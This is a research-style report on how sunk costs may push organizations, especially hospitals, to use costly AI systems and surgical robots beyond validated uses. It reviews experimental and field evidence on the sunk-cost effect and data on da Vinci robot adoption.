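# Sunk-cost pressure to deploy expensive AI systems beyond validated use cases

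## What sunk-cost pressure is and how to recognise it

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Sunk-cost pressure is pressure inside an organization to use a system because of what the organization spent on it. A hospital or bank that adopts an AI system may pay for licences, for connecting the software to its records and for months of staff training, and it can't recover most of that money even if nobody uses the system. The organization may then use the system for tasks on which nobody has tested it. Psychologists and economists have studied sunk costs since the 1970s, but very little of their work concerns AI, so much of the evidence comes from other expensive technologies, especially surgical robots.

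Usually only part of a purchase price is sunk. If a hospital can resell a $2 million machine for $800,000, the sunk part is $1.2 million. The cost of next year's service contract is not sunk while the hospital can still cancel it. Money already spent fitting software to one hospital's records is almost entirely sunk, because no one else would buy that work.

The psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985) stated the textbook rule that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions." A simple model in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) shows why. A buyer has paid a price p for something and must choose how long, t, to use it. Use brings a benefit f(t) and has a cost c(t) in effort and running expenses, so the buyer ends up with f(t) − p − c(t). If each extra hour brings no more benefit than the last and costs no less, the best choice is the point where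 f′(t) = c′(t), where one more hour adds as much benefit as cost. The price p is the same at every t, so it does not affect the choice. The only cost that does is the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more use.

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to use or continue something more because more money went into it, even when future costs and benefits are unchanged. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 98 estimates of the effect and criticised earlier research for mixing two kinds of choice. A utilization decision is about how much, or for what purpose, to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. A progress decision is about whether to put more money into an unfinished project, such as the supersonic airliner Concorde. The paper distinguishes them by whether the benefit requires further investment and whether it is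 available now or only on completion.

Progress decisions can turn into escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a course of action after evidence that it is failing. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents the mechanism as a penalty for quitting of λ times the amount already spent, where λ measures the strength of the bias. Its example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability one third. The first round costs $3 and the next costs $4. After losing the first round, an unbiased player stops, because another round would lose 67 cents on average. A player with λ = 1/3 feels that walking away costs $1, a third of the $3 already lost, so keeps playing.

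A hospital choosing which patients to treat with a machine it owns faces a utilization decision, while an AI developer choosing whether to fund another training run for an unfinished model faces a progress decision. Findings about one kind of decision cannot safely be applied to the other. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) even found that people investing real money in stages were less likely to continue the larger their first investment was, the reverse of the sunk-cost effect.

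### More use and new use

A validated use is a task, group of people and setting in which somebody has tested a system and found it adequate. *Cost of Robotic Surgery Remains Complex Equation* (Fox, 2026) quotes the surgeon Christopher Childers, who says any verdict about a surgical robot has to specify the method it competes with, the population and disease, and the outcome of interest. A verdict about an AI system has to be just as specific. Suppose a hospital has tested an AI system on chest X-rays of adults. Reading 400 adult X-rays a day instead of 200 is more of the validated use, but reading children's X-rays is an extension to an untested one. Reading adult X-rays at a second hospital with different scanners is also an extension until that hospital carries out local validation, meaning a test on its own data and in its own workflow. Validation is separate from legal authorization,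 since an authorized use may be poorly tested and a use outside the authorization (off-label use) may be well tested.

Research on sunk costs has mostly measured how much people use what they paid for. The economist Richard Thaler's 1980 formulation, which Roth and colleagues quote, concerns "the rate at which the good will be utilized". A theatregoer who attends more plays because the tickets were expensive is still using them for their usual purpose. Evidence that a higher price makes people use something more therefore doesn't show whether it also leads them to use it for untested purposes.

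Spare capacity plausibly links sunk-cost pressure to use beyond validated cases. If a hospital buys a machine that could treat 600 patients a year, but only 300 of its patients a year fall within the validated use, managers who want to keep the machine busy can exceed 300 only by finding other patients. Sunk-cost pressure will therefore probably do most harm where validated demand is small relative to the capacity the organization bought. Where validated demand is ample, the same pressure may only waste money.

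### Other reasons an expensive system gets heavy use

If a hospital pays a lot for a system and then uses it constantly, the sunk-cost effect could be the reason, but there are several other possible reasons, some of them sensible.

The next use of an expensive system may simply be cheap. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reprints a story that Arkes and Blumer told about Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. Edison found he could raise output by 25% while adding only 2% to his costs. He sold the extra lamps in Europe at a profit, for less than his average cost per lamp but much more than the extra lamps cost to make. He was ignoring what he had already spent, though from outside his effort to fill an expensive factory looks like the sunk-cost effect. Software often has the same cost structure, with high fixed costs and a low cost for each additional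 use.

Contracts can make this explanation hard to distinguish from the sunk-cost effect. Makers of surgical robots now offer what Fox describes as a pay-per-click model, in which the hospital pays little upfront and then a fee for every operation. This removes most of the sunk cost but also raises the marginal cost, so if hospitals on these contracts used their robots less than hospitals that bought outright, either explanation would fit. The same problem would arise in comparing companies that buy a flat AI licence with companies that pay by the query.

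Patient demand and competition for surgeons can also lead a hospital to use a robot, but these are not sunk-cost pressures, because they would exist even if the robot had been a gift. Brian Mitzman, who directs robotic surgery for the University of Utah's health system and is a paid proctor for the robot maker Intuitive, told Fox that patients now insist on robotic operations and that a hospital without a robot would have substantially fewer applicants for surgical posts.

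Managers may also push a system because their superiors judge them on how much people use it. This explanation overlaps with sunk cost more than the others do, because executives may have had the system's cost in mind when they set the usage target. The manager is then responding to an ordinary incentive, and any sunk-cost effect is in the executives' decision, so recognising it means asking why they set the target.

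Learning by use is another possible explanation. Staff get quicker and safer with practice, which makes each further use more worthwhile. They may also lose, or never acquire, the older skill. Mitzman says that surgeons now leave training able to operate with a robot and may need extra instruction in laparoscopy, the older keyhole method with hand-held instruments. Going back would then mean retraining staff, a future cost that a rational hospital should count.

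Selection is the hardest of these to rule out. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) gives the example of a good sold at different prices in different shops, with the prices assigned at random. Even then, people who buy at the high price value the good more on average, and they would have used it more whatever they paid. Likewise, hospitals that pay millions for a system are those that expected to need it.

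| Explanation | What heavy use should follow |
|---|---|
| Sunk-cost effect | The price paid, even when the next use costs and yields the same |
| Low marginal cost | The cost of the next use; a per-use fee should cut it |
| Customer demand and competition | Requests from customers and purchases by rivals |
| Managers judged on utilization | The start and end of the target, and whatever the target counts |
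| Learning by use | Accumulated experience, including experience that staff bring from elsewhere |
| Selection | Plans that the buyer made before the purchase |

Timing can also help identify sunk-cost pressure. Roth and colleagues found that in utilization decisions the sunk-cost effect weakens with time since payment, whereas skill builds up. Use that keeps rising for three years after a purchase therefore looks more like a result of learning or growing demand than of sunk-cost pressure.

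### When past spending is a good reason

Some economists object to calling it a fallacy to consider sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that doing so is often rational because past spending carries information, reputation is at stake, and money and time are limited.

The argument from information applies most directly to unfinished projects. In a 2007 version of the paper, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, McAfee and his co-authors consider a project whose total cost is unknown. Heavy past spending usually means that success is closer, which favours continuing. But if the project is still unfinished after that spending, this is also evidence that it needs more than anyone thought, which favours stopping. Past spending is uninformative only if the chance that the next dollar completes the project never changes. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga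 and Ely, 2011) adds a reason based on memory. People forget why they started something, and a large past outlay is a sign that their forecast at the time was good.

These arguments are weaker for a system that is finished and paid for. A high price may suggest that the buyer had good reasons to want the system for its intended uses, but it is very weak evidence about a task nobody considered. Reputation is a real motive for the executive who signed the contract and would look foolish if the system sat idle, but the executive's interest may differ from the organization's. The argument about limited money is the strongest, because an organization that has spent its budget on one system cannot afford a better one and may sensibly use what it has. Use would then rise with the price paid even if nobody reasoned badly, so a researcher who finds such a rise still has to check what the buyer could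 afford after the purchase.

### How average cost makes extra use look like a saving

Accounting can create sunk-cost pressure even where nobody feels regret. In an illustrative example, a hospital buys a machine for $2 million and uses it for 1,000 cases, so the purchase price works out to $2,000 a case. The hospital treats another 1,000 patients by an older method. Excluding the purchase price, a case costs $3,000 by the older method and $3,700 on the machine. A manager proposes moving the second group to the machine.

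| | 1,000 cases on the machine | 2,000 cases on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the machine | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Running cost of machine cases | $3,700,000 | $7,400,000 |
| Running cost of older method | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| Total for all 2,000 patients | $8,700,000 | $9,400,000 |
| Average cost of a machine case | $5,700 | $4,700 |

The cost per case in the table falls by $1,000, and a report on the machine would show a large gain in efficiency. But the hospital is spending $700,000 more. The $2 million is unchanged, and the hospital now charges half of it to the second group of patients. Using the machine on this group is worthwhile only if it gives each patient a benefit worth more than $700, and nobody knows whether it does if it hasn't been tested on similar patients.

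The illusory saving also grows with the machine's price. If the machine had cost $4 million, the apparent saving would have been $2,000 a case, but the true extra spending would still have been $700,000. A manager who trusts the average will therefore push harder for new cases the more the machine cost, which is the pattern that defines the sunk-cost effect.

Managers seem to reason from full costs. Al-Najjar, Baliga and Besanko (2008) cite surveys in which most managers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia considered fixed and sunk costs when setting prices, but caution that this habit need not change prices much.

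Real surgical robots have roughly this cost structure. Childers and Maggard-Gibbons (2018), in *Estimation of the Acquisition and Operating Costs for Robotic Surgery*, divided Intuitive's 2017 revenue by the number of operations and got $3,568 per operation. Of this, $1,038 was for the robots, $663 for service and $1,866 for instruments and accessories. Only the instrument cost recurs with each operation. By comparison, disposable instruments for common laparoscopic operations cost less than $1,000. Shorter hospital stays might make up the difference, but Childers and Maggard-Gibbons found few data to support that in comparisons with laparoscopy.

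Spreading the purchase price over more cases may not lower the average cost much. *Cost of ownership assessment for a da Vinci robot*, which draws on records from 14 American hospitals, reports that at a representative hospital with 424 robotic cases, the fixed cost was $984 per case and the variable cost, including staff and all supplies, was $8,025. If that hospital doubled its cases and its fixed costs stayed the same, the average cost per case would fall by about $490, from about $9,000.

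### The ideal test

To isolate the sunk-cost effect, a researcher has to vary only the price paid. Randomly varying prices in a shop doesn't achieve this, because people who buy at a high price may already value the product more, and because buyers may take a high price as a sign of quality. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues dealt with both problems in an online experiment. Participants bought a ticket to a paid counting task knowing that it would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, and learned the price only after committing. Everyone had agreed to the same gamble, so the groups differed only in what they paid. The price had a small effect on the time participants spent on the task.

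Mergers can provide a natural test of sunk-cost pressure. Guenzel studied those in which the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between signing and completion, the acquisition costs more, for reasons unrelated to the business acquired. Because the buyer pays in shares, the higher cost does not drain its cash, so a shortage of cash is a less likely explanation for its later decisions. Buyers that paid more because the market rose were somewhat less likely to sell the business later.

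These studies measured time spent on one task and the decision to keep or sell a company. A study of AI deployment would need a different outcome. Researchers could recruit a group of hospitals that agree to adopt the same diagnostic system, then set each hospital's price by lottery after it signs. The fee for each further use, the training and the staff targets would be identical, and the price differences would be small enough relative to each hospital's budget that a high price did not rule out alternatives. Before the lottery, the researchers would list the system's validated uses. Afterwards, they would count uses on and off the list separately and record whether a hospital had tested each new use before starting it. Sunk-cost pressure to deploy beyond validated uses would appear as more untested uses in the hospitals that drew high prices. If those hospitals only read more of the scans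 for which the system had passed its tests, that would be the familiar sunk-cost effect.

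## Experiments on whether paying more makes people use a thing more

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes a 1982 experiment that randomised the price of theatre season tickets, which nobody has yet done for a hospital's diagnostic system. The Ohio University Theater sold the tickets to the first 60 people who asked for one. Buyers were randomly assigned to pay $15, $13 or $8, and learned the price only after saying that they wanted a ticket. The seller told those who paid less that the discount was a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had come as couples, then counted the others' colour-coded ticket stubs at every performance.

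| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays | Whole season |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (18 buyers) | 4.11 | 2.28 | 6.39 |
| $13 (19 buyers) | 3.32 | 1.84 | 5.16 |
| $8 (17 buyers) | 3.29 | 2.18 | 5.47 |

In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than either discount group. In the second half, six to nine months after the purchase, the groups did not differ significantly.

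This is probably the best-known field experiment on sunk costs, but its evidence is fairly weak. The differences in the first half of the season were significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that any difference will favour the full-price group. They would have missed the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test. If people went to the theatre to get their money's worth, those who paid $8 should also have gone less than those who paid $13, but the two groups used almost the same number of tickets in the first half. Perhaps getting any discount at all made the season seem less valuable.

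Gourville and Soman (1998) also found evidence that the effect of paying fades. At an athletic club whose members paid every six months, attendance peaked in the month of payment and then fell until the next instalment. People gradually stop feeling what they paid, which psychologists call payment depreciation. If organizations behave the same way, an annual AI licence would renew the pressure to use the system every year, while the pressure from a single large purchase would fade.

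### Cars in Singapore and water purifier in Zambia

*Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (Ho, Png and Reza, 2017) tested whether the effect holds for a purchase much larger than a theatre ticket and closer in scale to business equipment. It studied car owners in Singapore, where the government limits traffic by making new cars very expensive. A buyer needs a certificate, valid for ten years, whose price the government sets by auction twice a month. The buyer also pays a registration tax tied to the car's import price. Owners who scrap or export the car early get some of this money back, but they never recover 20% of the certificate price or 25% of the tax. These two amounts, which are sunk on the day of purchase, averaged about S$17,000 on cars that cost about S$177,000, and varied with the auctions, the tax rate and import prices.

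The researchers used odometer readings from 45,195 service visits by 8,264 cars of a single brand. They estimated an elasticity of driving with respect to sunk cost of 0.048, so a 10% higher sunk cost was associated with about 0.5% more driving. Government policy raised the sunk cost by S$13,038 between 2009 and 2013. The researchers estimated that this increase added 86 kilometres of driving a month, or 5.6%, over the first four years of ownership.

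Selection could produce the same pattern, since people who drive little are less likely to buy a car when certificates are expensive. Ho and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at how driving changed as each car aged. In their model, a driver keeps a mental account of the sunk cost S for T months, and in month t drives an extra amount proportional to S × (T − t + 1). This extra driving falls to zero after month T, and it falls faster when S is larger. Selection would also make people who buy at high prices drive more, but it would not necessarily make their driving decline faster. Ho and colleagues compared each car with itself over time and found the steeper decline that the model predicts.

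In one of the simpler regressions by Ho and colleagues, driving was related to the sunk part of the certificate price but not to the sunk part of the tax. This weakens the evidence for a sunk-cost effect, because someone trying to get their money's worth should respond to both. Certificate prices rise when demand for cars is high, so some people who bought then may have had a temporary need to drive a lot. Ho and colleagues tested this explanation and rejected it. They also found that sunk costs increased driving in Hong Kong, where cars are expensive but the government does not explicitly impose a sunk cost. The effect is probably real but small.

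A larger randomised experiment found no sunk-cost effect. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) wanted to separate that effect from selection, which they call screening. Their team went door to door in Lusaka, Zambia, offering about 1,000 households a bottle of Clorin, a chlorine solution that disinfects drinking water. The offer price was random, between 300 and 800 kwacha (800 kwacha was about 25 US cents). Households that agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing a surprise random discount, which made the bottle free for 40% of them. The offer price therefore determined which households bought, while the discounted price was what they actually paid. About two weeks later, surveyors tested each household's water for chlorine and asked whether the household had treated it.

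The experiment found a screening effect. Among buyers, use rose by 4% for every 10% increase in the offer price, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. But among people offered the same price, those who ended up paying more were no more likely to put Clorin in their water. Ashraf and colleagues could rule out a sunk-cost effect roughly as large as the screening effect. Even households whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a sunk-cost effect did not show one in their use of Clorin. A similar experiment with insecticide-treated bed nets in Kenya, by Cohen and Dupas (2010), found no clear relation between price and use.

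Roth and colleagues offer two reasons why the Zambian study might have missed an effect. The first is that field studies draw less attention to the price than written scenarios do. That seems weak here, because the sellers had buyers count out the exact money and write the amount on a receipt. The second, which is more persuasive, is that Clorin can be stored, so a household that has paid for it is in no hurry to use it. The bottle was also very cheap, which may be another reason. An AI licence can't be stored in this way. A month that nobody uses is lost, as a theatre ticket is when its holder misses the play.

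### The average effect, and how much it varies

Although these results conflict, the meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues found a positive average effect, with d = 0.58 across 38 estimates for utilization decisions and d = 0.44 across 62 estimates for progress decisions. (These add up to 100 estimates, though the paper's abstract gives 98.) The difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of the high-cost and low-cost groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a d of 0.58 means that about 72% of people in the high-cost group use the product more than the average person in the low-cost group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

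The results varied across studies far more than chance would explain. After Roth and colleagues adjusted for seven features of the studies, including participants' age and the delay since payment, the underlying effect in utilization decisions still had a standard deviation of about 0.53. That is nearly as large as the average effect, so it isn't surprising that some settings, such as the one in Zambia, show no effect.

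Most of the studies also used hypothetical scenarios, which can mislead. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, that the two fell on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, which is consistent with a sunk-cost effect. But almost the same proportion of other students, 44 of 86, chose Michigan when they imagined picking one of the trips as a free prize. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake. A simpler reading is that many students assumed the more expensive trip must be better, even though they had been told to imagine preferring Wisconsin.

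The sunk-cost effect was smaller after a delay in utilization decisions but larger in progress decisions. In utilization decisions, d was about 0.6 lower after a moderate delay and 0.7 lower after a long one than when the choice came soon after payment, reductions as large as the average effect. In progress decisions, d was about 1.1 higher after a long delay. These results call for some caution because many of the delays were probably imaginary. The coders looked for phrases such as "several weeks later" in the materials. For utilization decisions, though, the effect also faded over real months and years in the studies of the theatre, the athletic club and the Singapore cars.

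If the effect of payment on use also fades for AI systems, sunk-cost pressure to find new uses should be greatest in the first months after purchase, when the buyer has had the least time to validate the system locally. Pressure to keep funding an unfinished system would be more likely to grow as the project took longer.

Training in economics doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the original ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that term in their textbook and lectures. Twenty of them chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues likewise found that familiarity with economics gave no significant protection in either kind of decision, but for progress decisions they had only three samples of non-students who knew economics. Garland and colleagues (1990), whom they cite, found no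 sunk-cost effect among people making decisions in a field they knew. It's therefore unclear how far the finding applies to an experienced hospital executive or chief technology officer.

### Decisions on behalf of an organization

Scenarios about companies can produce very large sunk-cost effects. In one of Arkes and Blumer's, the president of an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when a competitor launches a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget. In another version, the project had not yet started, and 10 of 60 would have spent the last $1 million of research funds on it.

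Part of that difference may come from a desire to finish things rather than from the money spent. A project that has used 90% of its budget is also nearly finished, and Roth and colleagues note that some researchers think earlier studies confused the sunk-cost effect with this desire. It could affect an AI developer with a half-trained model, but it would not push a hospital to find new uses for a system that already works.

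Two of Arkes and Blumer's other results are more relevant to that hospital. Students who had sunk money into the plane put its chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who had not. If the same happens with AI, managers who have paid for a system may sincerely overestimate how well it would do on a new task, and so see less need to test it. In the other scenario, a printing company has spent $200,000 and can buy a bankrupt competitor's much better press for $10,000. Of the students told that the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 77% would have bought the competitor's press, compared with 53% of those told it had gone on a new press. An organization may therefore stretch its expensive system to cover a new task because buying a second, more suitable one would make the first look like a waste.

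Personal responsibility makes people more reluctant to stop. In an experiment by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw (1976), business students who felt responsible for an investment that had lost money put more into it than students whose investment had done well. When Arkes and Blumer rewrote the airline scenario so that the reader was no longer the president, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. However, only 2 of 37 readers would have started the plane from scratch on the company's behalf, so a large effect remained even among people with no decision to defend. Bringing in a new manager would probably weaken the pressure but not remove it.

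*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews more than 35 years of research on what drives escalation of commitment. Roth and colleagues cite it for the point that the sunk-cost effect is only one driver. Others include the need to justify earlier decisions and the wish not to appear wasteful. They also mention a study by Vetter and colleagues (2012), in which sunk costs made people more inclined to stick with an earlier decision to outsource IT. That study is about keeping a supplier, so it gives little evidence about how widely a company uses what the supplier provides.

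An AI system often takes months of staff effort as well as money, and that effort may create its own sunk-cost pressure. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to advance imaginary projects by solving arithmetic problems. Each project had a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success, regardless of whether people solved the problems correctly. People were much more willing to take on another problem if they had already solved one for the same project. The design may exaggerate this effect, because only people who had chosen to start a project were offered the second choice. Earlier evidence on effort was mixed, and one well-known result failed to replicate. But when Petrov and colleagues repeated a 2001 study in which time spent had seemed to have almost no effect, they found one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association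 was 0.32 for time and 0.23 for money.

Very few of these studies observed real organizations. Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that escalation experiments usually give people a short description of a simple project at one point in time. A manager deciding how to use an AI system has colleagues, usage reports and months of experience with it, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

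Professional sport is a rare case of organizations deciding how much to use something they gave up a lot to get. A basketball team that picks a player early in the annual draft can't later use that pick on anyone else. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that American teams gave players drafted early more playing time than their performance justified, and Camerer and Weber (1999) later supported this finding. But Robalo and Sayag (2012), in *Information at a Cost*, note that Borland and colleagues (2011) found no such effect in Australian football. The evidence is therefore divided, even for organizations that measure performance closely and play every week.

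### Relying more on advice that costs money

Many AI systems give recommendations that a person can accept or reject, so price might affect how closely people follow a system as well as how often they consult it. In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (2008), the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino asked participants to guess the dates of events in American history, showed them another participant's guess as advice, and had them guess again. She measured reliance as the share of the distance from the first guess to the advice that the second guess covered, so ignoring the advice scored 0 and adopting it scored 1.

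In the first experiment, participants could choose whether to take the advice, and those who paid $4 for a set of 15 guesses gave it a weight of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for free advice. Only people who were unsure of themselves may have paid, so in the second experiment Gino gave everyone the advice and charged them for one of the two sets. Participants gave the paid advice a weight of 0.62 and the free advice 0.42. The advisers knew no more than the people they advised, so the best weight on average was 0.5. Charging for the advice moved people from relying on it slightly too little to relying on it too much.

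Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into her research, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). A summary in UW–Madison's *Harvard revokes tenure of embattled dishonesty researcher* reports that investigators found misconduct in four papers she had co-written. Gino maintains her innocence, according to the headline of Poets&Quants' *After losing tenure Francesco Gino maintains her innocence* (2025). The 2008 paper is not one of the four, since she wrote it alone, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it without independent support.

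In an experiment by Robalo and Sayag, participants had to judge which of two states, Left or Right, was the true one, knowing that Right had a 60% chance. Before deciding, they could sometimes see a ball drawn from an urn. Three of the urn's five balls were black if the state was Right, and one was black if it was Left. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a black ball should raise the probability of Right to 82% and a white one should lower it to 43%. One group saw the ball for free, another could choose to pay to see it, and a third had to pay.

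Both paying groups gave the ball more weight than the free group did. The third group had no choice about paying, so selection cannot explain its behaviour. The extra weight improved decisions by people who would otherwise have underused the evidence and worsened decisions by those who were already overreacting to it. A doctor who knows that the hospital paid millions for a diagnostic system may likewise defer to it more than its accuracy justifies. If nobody has measured its accuracy on a particular task, the doctor would have no figure to correct the mistake.

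### Whether any use will do

None of these experiments tested whether paying more leads people to use a product in unvalidated ways. Most studied individuals who spent their own money or imagined doing so.

The Zambian experiment came closest to this report's question, because households can also clean with Clorin instead of bleach. Ashraf and colleagues assumed that cleaning accounted for most of the Clorin that households bought but didn't put in their drinking water. In their model, buyers regret spending the money unless they use the bottle for drinking water, the purpose for which they bought it, so a household that paid more should clean with it less. On this view, sunk costs draw people towards the original purpose. In the Singapore model, by contrast, every kilometre driven eases the burden of the sunk cost, whatever the trip is for.

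These two models make opposite predictions for a hospital that has bought an AI system to read adult chest X-rays and has run out of them. The hospital has no reason to start on children's X-rays if only the original purpose can justify the cost, but they are the obvious next step if any use can. No experiment has tested which model fits better, but a hospital that judges its system by the total number of scans read already treats every use as equally good.

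## Prostate surgery after hospitals bought robots

Intuitive's da Vinci robot lets a surgeon at a console operate through small incisions with instruments on robotic arms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in July 2000, and by 2015 more than half of the American hospitals that treat cancer had one. Hospitals bought their robots in different years, so researchers can compare each hospital's behavior before and after its purchase. The experiments on tickets, cars and a water purifier provide little evidence of how organizations behave after paying for something. The robot studies do examine organizations, but nobody randomised which hospitals bought a robot or what they paid.

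*Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2021) puts the upfront price of a surgical robot at about $2 million. The price has not changed much. *Strategic Analysis of the Robotic Surgery Market* estimates that the latest model, the da Vinci 5, may cost between $1.8 million and $2.5 million.

Prostatectomy, the removal of the prostate to treat cancer, is a good operation to study because robots greatly changed how surgeons perform it. The prostate is hard to reach with hand-held laparoscopic instruments, so surgeons used to remove it through a large incision. By 2009, 85% of men who had the operation had it done robotically, according to OncLive.

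Neither higher Medicare payments nor strong clinical evidence explains such a rapid change. Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans over 65, paid hospitals and surgeons no more for a robotic prostatectomy than for a laparoscopic one, although robotic procedures cost hospitals about 13% more on average. The first randomised trial to compare robotic with open prostatectomy appeared in 2016, about 15 years after robotic prostatectomy became an authorised use, and found no benefit from the robot. Systematic reviews of randomised trials found that open, laparoscopic and robotic prostatectomy had similar outcomes. Brian Mitzman, the robotic surgery director quoted earlier, told the American College of Surgeons that several large recent trials suggest robotic surgery is at least as good as laparoscopy, but hospitals had bought their robots long before those trials.

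### How many more operations hospitals did

In an early study reported by OncLive, Daniel Makarov and colleagues (2011) looked at 554 hospitals between 2001 and 2005. The 67 that acquired a robot increased their prostatectomies by an average of 29.1 a year, while the others' fell by 4.8.

Neuner, See and colleagues (2011), in *The association of robotic surgical technology and hospital prostatectomy volumes*, studied 52 hospitals in Wisconsin. Hospitals that went on to buy a robot averaged 16.5 prostatectomies a quarter in 2002 and 24.8 in 2007–2008, a rise of 8.3. Hospitals that never bought one went from 4.5 to 3.1, a fall of 1.4. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the robot added 9.7 operations a quarter if the buyers' volume would otherwise have fallen by the same number. But the buyers started with almost four times the volume, so it may be more sensible to compare percentages.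 The buyers' volume grew by 50% while the others' shrank by 31%, so the buyers did about 118% more operations than if their volume had shrunk at the same rate. That is close to the 114% increase that Neuner and colleagues estimated after adjusting for differences between hospitals and regions.

Horn and colleagues used the percentage version of this method on a much larger sample. They counted traditional Medicare patients aged 65 or over at 2,261 American hospitals from 1998 to 2015. Of these hospitals, 1,093 adopted a robot and 1,168 did not. In their model, the expected number of patients at hospital h in year t is

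exp(αₕ + αₜ + β × adoption year + γ × later years).

The term αₕ captures everything constant about a hospital, such as being large or in a city, and αₜ captures whatever affected all hospitals in a given year. The coefficient γ is the lasting change at hospitals that had adopted a robot, relative to those that had not. Economists express it in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. A γ of 0.69, or 69 log points, multiplies the number of patients by e^0.69, or about 2.

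| Estimate by Horn and colleagues | Prostate cancer admissions | Prostatectomies |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital adopts a robot | 59 log points (80%) | 69 log points (99%) |
| Same, allowing each hospital its own trend | 36 log points (43%) | 43 log points (54%) |
| Same, comparing only hospitals that adopted at some point | 37 log points (45%) | 43 log points (54%) |
| Every hospital in a region adopts a robot | 28 log points (32%) | 34 log points (40%) |

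The main estimate is that adopting a robot doubled a hospital's prostatectomies, a modest increase of 7.6 Medicare patients a year at the average hospital. The estimate counts prostatectomies by any method, so the increase does not include patients whom the hospital would have operated on anyway and moved to the robot.

### New patients and other hospitals' patients

A hospital can do more prostatectomies without the total in its region rising. Suppose a region's two hospitals each do 50 a year, and one buys a robot and rises to 80. If the other falls to 20, the region still does 100, and 30 patients have only switched hospitals. Economists call this business stealing. If the other stays at 50, the region does 130, and the whole increase is market expansion.

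To separate business stealing from market expansion, Horn and colleagues repeated the analysis for 306 regions where patients tend to stay for specialist care. The regional effect would be zero under pure business stealing and about as large as the effect on a single hospital under pure market expansion. The regional effects were just under half as large as the hospital effects in log points, so both seem to have happened. The regional figures involve some extrapolation because they describe a move from no robots to a robot in every hospital, and most regions had fewer.

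There is also direct evidence that hospitals with robots took patients from their competitors. When the other hospitals in a region adopted robots, a hospital's own prostatectomies fell by about 18%, though this estimate was only just statistically significant. In Finland, the spread of robots led to an immediate, unplanned concentration of prostate surgery in fewer hospitals, according to research by Riikonen and colleagues cited in *Assessment of Out-of-Pocket Costs for Robotic Cancer Surgery in US Adults*.

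The market expansion took place while Medicare prostatectomies fell by 32%, as doctors increasingly chose to monitor slow-growing cancers instead of removing them. Some of the extra operations may therefore be ones that hospitals would have stopped performing if they had not bought robots. Patients who could safely have waited would still have risked incontinence and sexual dysfunction.

Horn and colleagues checked whether hospitals had filled their robots' schedules with poor candidates for surgery, such as very old men likely to die of something else first. The patients a hospital gained after adopting a robot were on average 3.9 years younger than its existing prostatectomy patients and had fewer chronic conditions. At the regional level, there was no detectable increase among men aged 75 or over.

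This is good evidence against the worst kind of overuse, but it doesn't rule out surgery on men who had little to gain from it. The Medicare records didn't show how advanced each cancer was. A healthy man of 67 with a small, slow-growing tumour is a safe candidate for surgery but may gain very little from it.

These hospitals mostly expanded an established use. The operation was the same and the added patients were, if anything, more suitable than the earlier ones, but the setting sometimes changed. Horn and colleagues point out that results are widely thought to depend on a surgeon's experience with the robot, so spreading patients across more hospitals could make outcomes worse. *Association of surgeon and hospital volume with short-term outcomes* notes that even some small Swedish hospitals have invested in robots. *Association of hospital volume with perioperative and oncological outcomes*,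 a study of 2,753 patients at eight Japanese institutions, is fairly reassuring. At hospitals that did 100 or fewer robotic prostatectomies a year, operations took longer and patients lost more blood, but cancer control and early recovery of continence were similar to those at busier hospitals.

### Japan and South Korea

The American results could be a product of American healthcare, where hospitals compete and advertise heavily. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* (Funada, Kamei and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Japan, where social health insurance has covered robotic prostatectomy since 2012. The study followed 288 hospitals from 2016 to 2023. Of these, 189 had a robot at the start, 77 acquired their first during the study and 22 did not acquire one.

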